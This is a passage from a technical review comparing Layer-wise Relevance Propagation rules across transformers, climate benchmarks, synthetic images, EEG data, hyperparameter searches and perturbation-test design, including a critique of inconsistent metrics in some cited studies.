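| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The researchers conclude that fixing attention helps most in the middle and late layers. On SST, the correlation supports this, and fixing layer 10 gave the largest gain of any single layer. On IMDB, fixing the middle layers helped, but fixing only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, although the perturbation score rose.

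In the SST perturbation test, using AttnLRP's rules in the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other eleven scored 0.98, well above either method alone. On IMDB, the same mixture was only 0.01 better than CP-LRP. Mixing attention rules can therefore improve on using a single one, but the best mixture differed between two collections of film reviews and between two measures, even though the models had the same architecture.

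You et al. limit their conclusions to BERT and the small attention network. They note that masking tokens can create unusual inputs and that they tested only a few of the possible rules. They suggest, as a possible remedy, treating a larger part of the attention layer as one unit during propagation, much as canonization merges batch normalization with a neighbouring layer. They did not develop this idea.

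### A grammar test on six language models

Arras, Puri and colleagues chose a task in which grammar determines the relevant evidence. They used about 29,000 English sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of the verb. The researchers attributed the difference between the two forms' scores to the input words, and a good attribution should point to the subject.

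They compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which divides the final score among the contributions that layers add along the skip connections and also treats attention weights as constants. The first three columns of results show how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens, and the last three show the share of positive relevance assigned to the subject.

| Model | CP-LRP, top two | AttnLRP, top two | ALTI-Logit, top two | CP-LRP, share | AttnLRP, share | ALTI-Logit, share |
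|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.208 | 0.260 | – |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.187 | 0.224 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.342 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.221 | 0.387 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.266 |

AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, and CP-LRP was better on GPT-2. The ranking was the same for both sizes of each model, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Scores are not comparable between BERT and the other models, because BERT's input also includes the words after the verb and is nearly three times as long on average. Random attributions placed the subject in the top two about 8 percent of the time on BERT, compared with 28 percent on GPT-2 and 24 percent on Llama.

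On a fourth measure, which required positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance elsewhere, all three methods scored below random attributions. The researchers conclude that this requirement is unsuitable because other words can legitimately support the correct verb form. They also note that the automatic parser they used to identify the subjects makes some mistakes.

The researchers could not explain why the best method changed with the model family. Gated feed-forward layers may partly explain AttnLRP's lead on Llama, since the equal split in such layers also improved the results on Llama 2, but they cannot explain its lead on BERT, which has none. BERT and GPT-2 contain the same types of layer, although they place layer normalization differently and only BERT uses context from both directions. A recipe that assigns rules by layer type would treat the two models alike,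 so it would have used the weaker of the two LRP methods on one of them.

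## Evidence from different kinds of data

The results for BERT and GPT-2 showed that layer type alone does not determine which rule works best. The data may matter too. Pixel values lie between fixed bounds, while a climate map may record deviations from an average, which can be positive or negative. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records scalp voltages, which also vary above and below zero. Most propagation rules multiply these values by weights, so the result can depend on what zero means and whether negative values occur. The effect of the data is hard to test because researchers who use a new kind of data usually use a new network too, and few experiments change only one of the two.

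### Temperature anomalies with a known attribution

Climate researchers have built artificial tasks in which they know how much each input contributes. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, simulated a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are anomalies, meaning deviations from the seasonal average. They have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and nearby points vary together as they do in real observations. The quantity to predict is a sum of separate functions, one for each grid point:

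$$F(x) = \sum_i C_i(x_i), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ is made of straight pieces with different slopes, so a warm anomaly can have a different effect from a cold one of the same size. Because the function only adds the points' contributions together, point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ compared with average conditions.

A fully connected ReLU network with six hidden layers explained slightly more than 99 percent of the variance on unseen maps. The researchers then correlated each method's attributions with the true contributions on 100,000 maps. The average correlation was about 0.8 for LRP-0, which these papers call LRP-z, and about the same for gradient × input, integrated gradients and removing one point at a time.

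The z+ rule did worse. It gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so a single map cannot show evidence both for and against the prediction. Its maps matched the absolute size of all the contributions better than they matched the supporting contributions alone. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as supporting evidence, although the Atlantic counted against the prediction. The problem disappeared when the researchers explained a linear model instead. This fits the earlier two-layer example, in which z+ missed a cancellation between two hidden neurons.

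The benchmark suits LRP-0 in one respect. A grid point at its average value is an input of zero, which by definition contributes nothing, and LRP-0 never assigns relevance to such an input.

### Circles and squares

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) built a second benchmark for convolutional networks. Each image is 65 × 65 pixels, with a value of 1 on the outlines of circles and squares and 0 everywhere else. The network has to decide whether circles or squares cover more pixels in total. Compared with a blank image, each circle pixel is evidence for the answer "circles" and each square pixel is evidence against it, so the true attribution includes both positive and negative values.

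The network has three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and three dense layers. It classified slightly more than 99 percent of the test images correctly. For the examples that the researchers discuss in detail, the correlations with the true attribution were roughly as follows:

| Rules | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, z+ in convolutions | 0.8 to 0.9 |
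| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Uniform z+ | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Across many more images, the composite again correlated most strongly with the ground truth and z+ most weakly. When the researchers examined why the network had rejected a class, z+ assigned negative relevance to every shape because the score of that class was negative. This benchmark is better evidence for composites than the localization scores on photographs because it penalizes a rule for getting the sign wrong.

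LRP-0 did well on the temperature anomalies but only moderately on the shapes. We can't attribute the drop to the data, because the network also changed from fully connected to convolutional. The composite could not have outperformed LRP-0 on the first benchmark, because the two are identical in a network with only fully connected layers.

### Changing only the encoding

In a further experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues kept the network's behaviour fixed and changed only the numbers that represent the image. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes had a value of 0 and the background −1. To compensate, they adjusted the biases in the first layer:

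$$b'_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk}.$$

The predictions and all the activations above the input stayed the same. But LRP-0, z+ and the composite without a flat layer now highlighted only the edges of the shapes. The composite with the flat rule produced the same map as before. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar maps, so the adjusted biases did not cause the change.

A single first-layer neuron can reproduce the effect. Suppose it takes as input two pixels on a shape and one background pixel next to them, with weights of 2, 1 and −1 and no bias. Its weighted sum is 3, and we also set its relevance to 3. After the shift, the bias is 2 and the sum is still 3.

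| Rule | Original pixels (1, 1, 0) | Shifted pixels (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1), and 2 to the bias |
| z+ | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1), and 2 to the bias |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| w² | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Box | (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) |

After the shift, LRP-0 and z+ can give relevance only to the background pixel, and only neurons near the edge of a shape receive input from both kinds of pixel. The flat rule avoids this but gives the background pixel as much relevance as the others, which probably explains its coarser maps and its lower correlation on the original images. Mamalakis and colleagues did not test the w² rule or the box rule. As in the earlier example of recoded pixels, the shift does not affect either rule if the box rule's bounds move too.

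The experiment is unusually clear evidence that which first-layer rule is adequate can depend on the data, because nothing else about the explained function changed. Shifts in the data's zero point are common in practice, for example when converting temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius or replacing raw measurements with anomalies.

Whether a score of zero is a mistake depends on what the input is being compared with. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution in a regression problem is ill-defined until someone chooses a reference point, even for a very simple model. If the reference is the average climate, a grid point at its average should receive no relevance, and LRP-0 correctly gives it none. If the reference is an empty image whose pixels all equal −1, a shape coded as 0 should receive most of the relevance. Even in the first layer, where the argument from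 the input range was strongest, choosing a rule therefore requires knowing the reference point as well as the range of the inputs.

### One set of climate maps, two networks

Most climate predictions have no known correct attribution. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations on one such problem, using the same data for two architectures. The data are annual temperature maps from 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080. Each map has 144 × 95 grid points, with the values at each point standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fully connected network and a convolutional network learned to assign each map to its decade, with similar accuracy.

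The researchers tested explanation methods for robustness, faithfulness, complexity, localization and randomization. They converted the results into skill scores, where a random map scores 0 and a perfect explanation scores 1. On the fully connected network, LRP-0 was among the most faithful methods, with a skill of up to 0.6, while z+ reached at most 0.42. The z+ rule also had the lowest skill in the randomization tests.

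The z+ rule had the highest localization skill on the fully connected network but the second lowest on the convolutional one. Both networks used the same data, so the reversal, if real, must come from the architecture. However, no method scored above 0.33, and the target region, a patch of the North Atlantic that cools as the rest of the world warms, may have been a poor choice.

On the convolutional network, the composite was the most robust method, but it was less faithful than LRP-0 and had the lowest localization skill. Bommer and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings by Mamalakis and colleagues. They suggest that the composite gives up some faithfulness to produce maps that are easier to read.

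The network's design may also explain the contradiction. It has only one convolutional layer, so the gradient has few layers in which to become noisy, and the composite has little noise to remove. That layer also takes the temperatures as its direct input. If the composite uses z+ there, as composites usually do, it ignores negative contributions from grid points, even though the anomalies have both signs.

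Mamalakis and colleagues got the opposite result with a deeper network, which had eight convolutional and two dense layers. They trained it to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, on maps of wind and water vapour. The LRP-0 maps were too noisy to interpret, while the composite maps clearly showed wind patterns linked to the rivers. There was no ground truth, and the network was right only 62 percent of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the benchmark with circles and squares. Still, both studies used standardized climate fields, and LRP-0 worked in the shallow networks and failed in the deep one, so depth is a more plausible explanation than the type of data.

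The earlier comparison on photographs is consistent with this. Montavon and colleagues report that z+ was the more stable rule on GoogLeNet, which is deeper than CaffeNet.

### Questions about synthetic pictures

The strongest result against the usual composite comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), whose later version includes the reply to Sixt and colleagues. CLEVR-XAI pairs computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The pictures have three colour channels, with values between 0 and 1. For 39,761 simple questions, only one object matters, and the researchers know exactly which pixels belong to it. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations.

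The model explained was a relation network with four convolutional layers for the picture and an LSTM for the question. It combines their outputs in four dense layers, adds up the results and classifies the answer with three more dense layers. It answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly.

The researchers used two measures of accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the target object. For rank accuracy, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and counted how many lie on it. They tried LRP-ε and z+ uniformly and in mixtures, with the box, w² or flat rule as options for the first layer. They chose the best setting on the simple questions and used it for the complex ones. In the last two columns below, the target is any object the question singles out, and counting questions are excluded.

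| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, mass | Complex, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+ in hidden layers, box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The nearly uniform setting, which is the composite from the original deep Taylor decomposition, performed best. Replacing z+ with LRP-ε in the last three layers, while keeping the box rule, gave slightly worse or equal results, with a tie on questions about colour. Using LRP-ε in all the dense layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer performed very poorly. The experiment therefore supports a special rule for the pixels but is evidence against the usual change of rule near the output. Merging batch normalization into the neighbouring layers did not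 improve the results.

The scoring favours z+, though. Before computing accuracy, Arras and colleagues converted the relevance of the three colour channels into one positive number per pixel, so separating evidence for an answer from evidence against it, as LRP-0 and LRP-ε do, doesn't improve a rule's score. A map also scores well for finding the object in the question, even if the map would look the same for a different answer. Sixt and Landgraf later found this behaviour in z+ maps on the same kind of network. Uniform z+ came last on the benchmark with circles and squares, which does test the sign of relevance.

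Arras and colleagues attribute the failure of uniform LRP-ε to the spatial structure of vision networks, since the rule had worked well on text. The way pixels are encoded may also have contributed. The grey background carries no information, but its pixel values are well above zero, so any method that multiplies by the input can give it relevance. Integrated gradients was strongly affected by the choice of reference image, with a mass accuracy of 0.27 for black and 0.71 for the average colour. The researchers expect that centring the pixel values around zero would probably have improved gradient × input, although they did not test this. Uniform LRP-ε with a small ε is close to that method in a ReLU network. Applying the bias adjustment of Mamalakis and colleagues to the relation network would show how much of the failure comes from the encoding.

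### Forecasts of changing systems

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compares LRP rules on a system that changes over time, the Lorenz-63 model, which describes a simplified form of convection with three equations and behaves chaotically. The network takes the system's three variables, standardized to a mean of zero, and predicts their values a short time later. It has three hidden layers with ReLUs and explained 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data.

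The researchers used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 throughout the network, then replaced it in the penultimate layer alone with either LRP-γ or z+. They correlated the attributions with gradient × input at 500 points. The correlation was 0.95 for both LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 for z+. Ignoring signs, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. Using z+ in a single layer therefore changed the explanation considerably. z+ also gave more weight to one part of the system's path, because it favours states in which the predicted value rises.

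Researchers warn that rules favouring positive contributions can distort the balance between opposing processes, which forecasters often want to understand. But they add that these rules may suit a search for the drivers of an extreme event such as a heatwave.

The known equations also provide a reference that does not depend on the network. For gradient × input and LRP, the researchers computed this reference by multiplying each variable by the exact derivative of the physical system. Because this is the formula of gradient × input, agreement with the reference cannot show that gradient × input or LRP-ε is a better attribution than z+. Agreement mainly shows whether the network has learned the physical derivatives. Sometimes the network had not learned them, and the explanations could differ most from the physics where the forecasts were most accurate. A rule that correctly describes what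 the network does can therefore score poorly against a ground truth taken from the process that generated the data.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* also uses data with a known answer, in this case simulated time series in which the researchers knew which past values influence which later ones. They trained a transformer to forecast the series, used LRP to recover these links, and compared the result with established methods for finding causes in time series. Researchers could use the same simulations to rank propagation rules, but only by how well each rule finds the links, because the procedure ignores the sign of the relevance.

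### Brain signals, scans and movement data

EEG researchers have compared explanation methods, but their results are more informative about LRP as a whole than about its individual rules. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) planted known features in simulated recordings and tested twelve methods that work backwards through a network. They found several methods unreliable when they randomized the network's weights or the labels, and they recommended DeepLIFT.

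*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* tested explanation methods on EEG classifiers. LRP, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed similarly and beat random attributions. Removing the data points that these methods ranked highest, less than a tenth of the total, lowered the probability of the predicted class to below 0.2. Saliency maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation had been competitive on photographs and on CLEVR-XAI, so a method that works on images may not work on EEG. However, the networks also differed, so the type of data may not be the only cause. The comparison included LRP as a single method, which leaves open whether EEG needs LRP-ε, z+ or a mixture.

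*Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* uses LRP-ε and DeepLIFT for an EEG network because they had done better in an earlier comparison on EEG data.

Others took their rules from guidance or software developed for image classifiers:

| Study | Data | Rules | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) | EEG of people with and without autism | LRP-αβ with α = 2 in convolutions, LRP-ε in dense layers | A preset in the iNNvestigate software |
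| *Interpretable Deep Learning for the Remote Characterisation of Ambulation in Multiple Sclerosis* (2021) | Smartphone recordings of walking | LRP-αβ in convolutions, LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in dense layers | Earlier guidance on LRP |
| *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) | Magnetic resonance images of the brain | A mixture that depends on layer type and depth, without biases | A published recommendation |

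The choice of rules here follows custom. The rules may well be suitable, but the reasons given for them come from other data. The risk that they are unsuitable is probably smallest for the brain scans, whose values have a minimum and a maximum, as pixels do, so the box rule can be used in the same way. EEG and movement signals can be positive or negative and have no natural bounds. For a first layer with such inputs, deep Taylor decomposition would lead to the w² rule, but both composites for these signals apply LRP-αβ to the convolution that receives the raw data.

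## Searching for the best rules and the effect of the quality measure

The EEG and movement studies took their rules from work on images. A researcher can instead try many settings on the network in question and keep the one that scores best on a quality test. The chosen rule then depends on the test as well as on the network.

### Settings, objective and cost

Let $\theta$ be a complete list of settings, such as a rule and a parameter for each layer, and let $R_\theta(x)$ be the heatmap that these settings produce for image $x$. With a quality measure $Q$ and $N$ images, the search looks for

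$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Q\big(R_\theta(x_n), f, x_n\big).$$

The measure includes the network $f$ because a perturbation test reruns it on altered images. Most such tests use only how the pixels rank by relevance. A small change in $\theta$ either has no effect on this ranking or changes it abruptly, so the search cannot follow a gradient and has to compare the scores of different values of $\theta$.

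The number of possible settings grows very quickly with the number of layers. VGG-16 has 16 weight layers, so six candidate values of γ in each would give $6^{16}$, or about 2.8 trillion, settings. In the TU Berlin master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino (2022) reports that an evaluation took about 4 seconds for the forward pass, 4 seconds for LRP and 5 minutes for the perturbation test. At that speed, trying all the settings would take more than 25 million years, almost all of it spent on the perturbation test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* likewise warns that perturbation tests can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

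Researchers shorten the search by letting several layers share one setting, limiting the candidate values, or concentrating on settings similar to those that have already scored well. Any of these shortcuts can miss the best setting.

### A grid search over γ

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde and colleagues searched for the best γ on VGG-13 with batch normalization, a network with ten convolutional and three dense layers. They divided the layers into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and the dense layers. Each group could have a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which ranges from LRP-0 to nearly z+. They tried all 1,296 combinations with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations.

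The scores for each value of γ in each group were averaged over all 216 combinations in the other groups and plotted. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest convolutions, and the other groups had no effect. Whether the heatmap changed with the class depended mostly on γ in the dense layers, which fits the earlier finding that these layers separate the classes. For faithfulness, the best γ in the lowest layers depended strongly on canonization, so an analyst who tunes the rules before merging batch normalization may end up with the wrong setting.

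The best combination was different for each measure, and the resulting heatmaps looked different. But a high γ in the lowest layers reduced noise, which helped faithfulness, localization and simplicity. Montavon's composite for VGG-16 also uses LRP-γ in the lower convolutions, although he chose its values without such a search.

The averages can hide interactions between layers, such as the one Kohlbrenner and colleagues found between using the flat rule in the first layer and the value of α. Choosing the value with the best average in each of the four groups therefore may not produce the best combination.

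Pahde and colleagues also compared three fixed settings on several networks, and the results show more directly how the measures disagree. The scores below are for canonized networks on ImageNet photographs. Rank and mass are the two localization measures from CLEVR-XAI, applied here to boxes around the objects. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Network and rules | Faithfulness | Rank | Mass | Sparseness | Change under small perturbations | Similarity between classes |
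|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uniform z+ | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, composite with α = 2 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16, composite with z+ | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0, uniform z+ | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0, composite with α = 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
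| EfficientNet-B0, composite with z+ | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

On VGG-16, the composite with α = 2 was best at putting relevance inside the box but worst at ranking the pixels there highest. The ranking of rules therefore depends on how localization is measured, even when the boxes are the same. Uniform z+ was the most robust setting on this network, but its maps had a similarity of 1.00 between classes. Such maps can be more robust partly because they hardly respond to the class.

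The composite with α = 2 tied for the most faithful setting on VGG-16 but was the least faithful on EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues concluded that it does not suit EfficientNets. A researcher who tuned the rules on VGG-16 and reused them on EfficientNet-B0 without retesting would not have noticed the problem.

### Checking the established VGG-16 settings

Bermúdez Schettino tested whether the settings practitioners already use on VGG-16 are close to the best available. He used 50 ImageNet photographs of axolotls and two composites, both with the box rule at the pixels. The first came from Montavon's tutorial, and its free parameters were γ in the lower convolutions and ε in the upper ones. The second used only LRP-γ above the pixel layer, with γ decreasing toward the output. Its two free parameters were the values of γ for convolutions 6 to 8 and 9 to 11.

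Each parameter took 16 values between 0 and 1, most close to 0, which gave 256 settings per composite. The perturbation test divided each photograph into 784 patches and filled the removed patches with colours from their surroundings. A smaller area under the score curve is better when the test removes the most relevant patches first, and a larger area is better when it removes the least relevant first.

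| Composite | Best setting, most relevant first | Area | Best setting, least relevant first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | γ ≈ 0.27, ε ≈ 1.0 | 243 | γ ≈ 0.14, ε ≈ 1.0 | 629 |
| Decreasing γ | γ ≈ 0.14 and 0.04 | 251 | γ ≈ 0.07 and 0.07 | 605 |

The tutorial sets both γ and ε to 0.25. In the search using the most-relevant-first test, the best γ was almost the same, but the best ε was four times as large. That ε was at the upper end of the range searched, so a larger value might have scored better. Bermúdez Schettino had left out larger values because the scores levelled off there in preliminary runs. He judged the tutorial's settings to be relatively close to the optimum, and the heatmaps from the best settings looked much like the tutorial's.

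Removing patches in the reverse order lowered the optimal γ for the tutorial composite. The thesis gives the new value as zero in the discussion but as about 0.14 beside the best heatmap. Bermúdez Schettino attributes the shift to the different purposes of the two tests. A larger γ strengthens supporting evidence, while removing the least relevant patches first mainly tests whether the explanation has correctly identified evidence against the class.

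The tutorial composite, which has four rules, beat the simpler one by 3 to 4 percent in both tests. This is slight evidence for mixing rule types, because 50 photographs of one species are too few to show that such a small lead would hold for other classes. Bermúdez Schettino concludes that no setting is best for every purpose.

### An evolutionary search

In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) gave each layer of VGG-16 its own parameter. In each search, all layers used the same rule, either LRP-αβ with β = α − 1 or LRP-ε. There were too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. In each round, it draws 100 candidate settings from a normal distribution, scores them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. A search ran for up to 300 rounds, or 30,000 settings. The researchers scored the candidates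 on a batch of 64 ImageNet images.

They compared the results with untuned LRP-0 and several methods outside LRP, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. Lower values are better in the last column.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| LRP-ε, tuned | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
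| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet they report scores of 1.46 for tuned LRP-αβ and 2.24 for LIME. Their code must have computed something other than the measure they define, so the faithfulness scores need caution.

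The other two measures have similar problems. The paper gives sensitivity a range of 0 to 1, but LRP-0 scores 1.16. Its formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the Euclidean length of the map. This ratio is 1 when a single pixel holds all the relevance and 2 when four pixels share it equally, so it can never fall below 1 and increases as the map becomes less sparse. Yet all the reported sparseness scores are below 1. They may come from a more suitable formula, but a reader cannot tell which formula was used.

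Tuned LRP-ε also had oddly low faithfulness, scoring 0.058 compared with 0.086 for LRP-0. The search could have chosen an ε close to zero, which would have made the rule almost identical to LRP-0. It may have missed the better values, or the setting may have suited the 64 tuning images but not the others. The baselines also came from a separate software library, which may implement LRP differently.

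Even if the scores are sound, they show only that tuned LRP-αβ beats LRP-0 and methods outside LRP. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a standard composite, so their experiment can't show whether a search of 30,000 trials gives better results than a preset that a user can select in one line of code.

Zhang and colleagues also let the search assign different rules to different layers, but this did not consistently beat a single rule with a separate parameter for each layer. They attribute the result to the difficulty of searching so many combinations and the computation it requires. The larger search space contains every single-rule setting, so its best setting cannot be worse on the same objective. The result therefore reflects the limits of the search more than the value of mixing rules.

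Tuning for sparseness produced heatmaps that traced the outlines of objects, while tuning for faithfulness or low sensitivity highlighted broader regions. When the researchers optimized two measures together, they still reached nearly the same scores as in the separate searches, such as 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.67 for sparseness. Pahde and colleagues had found more conflict between measures. A search with a separate parameter in every layer may have enough freedom to satisfy both measures, although the doubts about the scores apply here too.

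### Tuning rules to prune a network

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, tuned LRP for pruning, which removes parts of a network to save computation. They used LRP to score convolutional filters, neurons and attention heads instead of pixels, removed the least relevant ones first, and measured the remaining accuracy without retraining. They tuned LRP to maximize the area under the accuracy curve over 20 pruning rates, from 0 to 95 percent. This test needs no artificial images because it leaves the photographs unchanged.

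The researchers split each network into the dense layers at the top, the lowest quarter of the remaining layers, the highest quarter, and the layers in between. A Bayesian search, which uses a statistical model of earlier scores to decide what to try next, reduced the number of candidate settings by 50 to 90 percent. A grid search then covered the remaining settings. For the comparison below, the networks distinguished only three ImageNet classes, and the researchers computed relevance scores from ten images per class.

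| Parts removed | Tuned rules | Composite known for faithful heatmaps | Uniform z+ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization, filters | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
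| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

For the four convolutional networks, the search selected LRP-ε for every convolution, and only ResNet-18 did better with another rule in its dense layer. Hatefi and colleagues set ε to 0.000001, so the rule was practically LRP-0, which makes the noisiest heatmaps in deep networks. They suggest it still did best because gradients are less noisy in the intermediate layers than at the pixels, and because adding up the relevance over a whole filter averages out much of the remaining noise.

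Sarpong and Commey state that composites are empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule. Pruning convolutional networks is an exception, if keeping accuracy high counts as evidence that the relevance scores are faithful. But LRP-ε's lead over the established composite is uncertain. The pruning study's appendix describes that composite as z+ in the dense layers and LRP-ε elsewhere, the reverse of what Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested. If the researchers ran it that way, it differed from using LRP-ε throughout only in the dense layers, and they did not compare LRP-ε with the usual composite.

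In the vision transformer, mixing rules improved on LRP-ε alone for neurons in linear layers but not for attention heads. For the neurons, the best mixture used LRP-ε in the lowest quarter of the network, LRP-αβ in the middle and LRP-γ above, and held attention fixed as CP-LRP does. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for LRP-ε alone. For the heads, a different mixture and LRP-ε alone both scored 0.85. Removing heads by their z+ relevance was slightly worse than removing them at random.

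The researchers then used the rules tuned for pruning to make heatmaps with the same transformer. On about 1,000 images, these heatmaps were noisier and less faithful in a perturbation test than those from the composite in *AttnLRP*, which had done much worse at pruning. Both tests used the same network and kind of data, so which rules worked better depended on what was being explained, the network's inner parts or the pixels.

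Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues later used LRP to prune language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025). A rule that is good for pruning may again be poor at explaining which words mattered.

### How the removal of pixels decides the winner

A perturbation test also involves choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* splits a faithfulness measure into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one and how it combines the results. In the axolotl experiment, reversing the order of removal changed only the comparisons, but the best value of γ still changed.

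Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the setup of a test affects its ranking of attribution methods. They combined four patch sizes, five ways of filling the removed patches and two versions of ResNet-50, which gave 40 tests. On 100 ImageNet images, these tests ranked the same methods in 17 different orders when the most relevant patches were removed first, and in 23 when the least relevant were removed first. Someone who wanted to promote a particular method could therefore choose a test that favoured it.

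In one comparison, the ranking of integrated gradients and LRP reversed almost completely when the researchers changed how they filled the gaps left by removed image patches. When they used pieces of random training images, integrated gradients ranked above LRP if they removed the most relevant patches first, and below it if they removed the least relevant first. When they used a diffusion model to paint realistic content into the gaps, LRP ranked higher in the first case and lower in the second.

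Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the score that remains when patches are removed in random order. If this random baseline is 0.8, an explanation can beat it by up to 0.8 when the most relevant patches are removed first, but by only 0.2 when the least relevant are removed first. A harsher way of filling in the removed patches might lower the baseline to 0.2 and reverse these limits. Each test therefore separates good explanations from bad ones well only in part of the baseline's range.

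Their solution is to subtract one curve's area from the other. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ be the areas for the two orders, and $B$ the random baseline. The two gains over random removal add up to

$$(B - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - B) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}},$$

so the baseline cancels. With this combined score, the 40 tests produced only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's own score across the tests fell from more than 0.01 for either order alone to 0.0005. The tests of MambaLRP and AttnLRP already used a difference of this kind, while Pahde and colleagues and Bermúdez Schettino scored each order separately or used only one.

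A consistent ranking can still be wrong. Blücher and colleagues also ranked quite different methods and included LRP as a single entry. Two values of γ produce much more similar heatmaps than LRP and integrated gradients do, so the remaining noise in the combined score could still determine which value ranks higher.

The shape of the removed area causes another problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared removing highly ranked pixels with removing random ones and found that isolated missing pixels can lower the score regardless of the information they held. A search that removes single pixels could then favour rules that produce scattered, noisy heatmaps, because removing scattered pixels does more damage to the image. Removing patches reduces this risk but makes the test less sensitive to fine detail.

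### Fitting the explanation to the test

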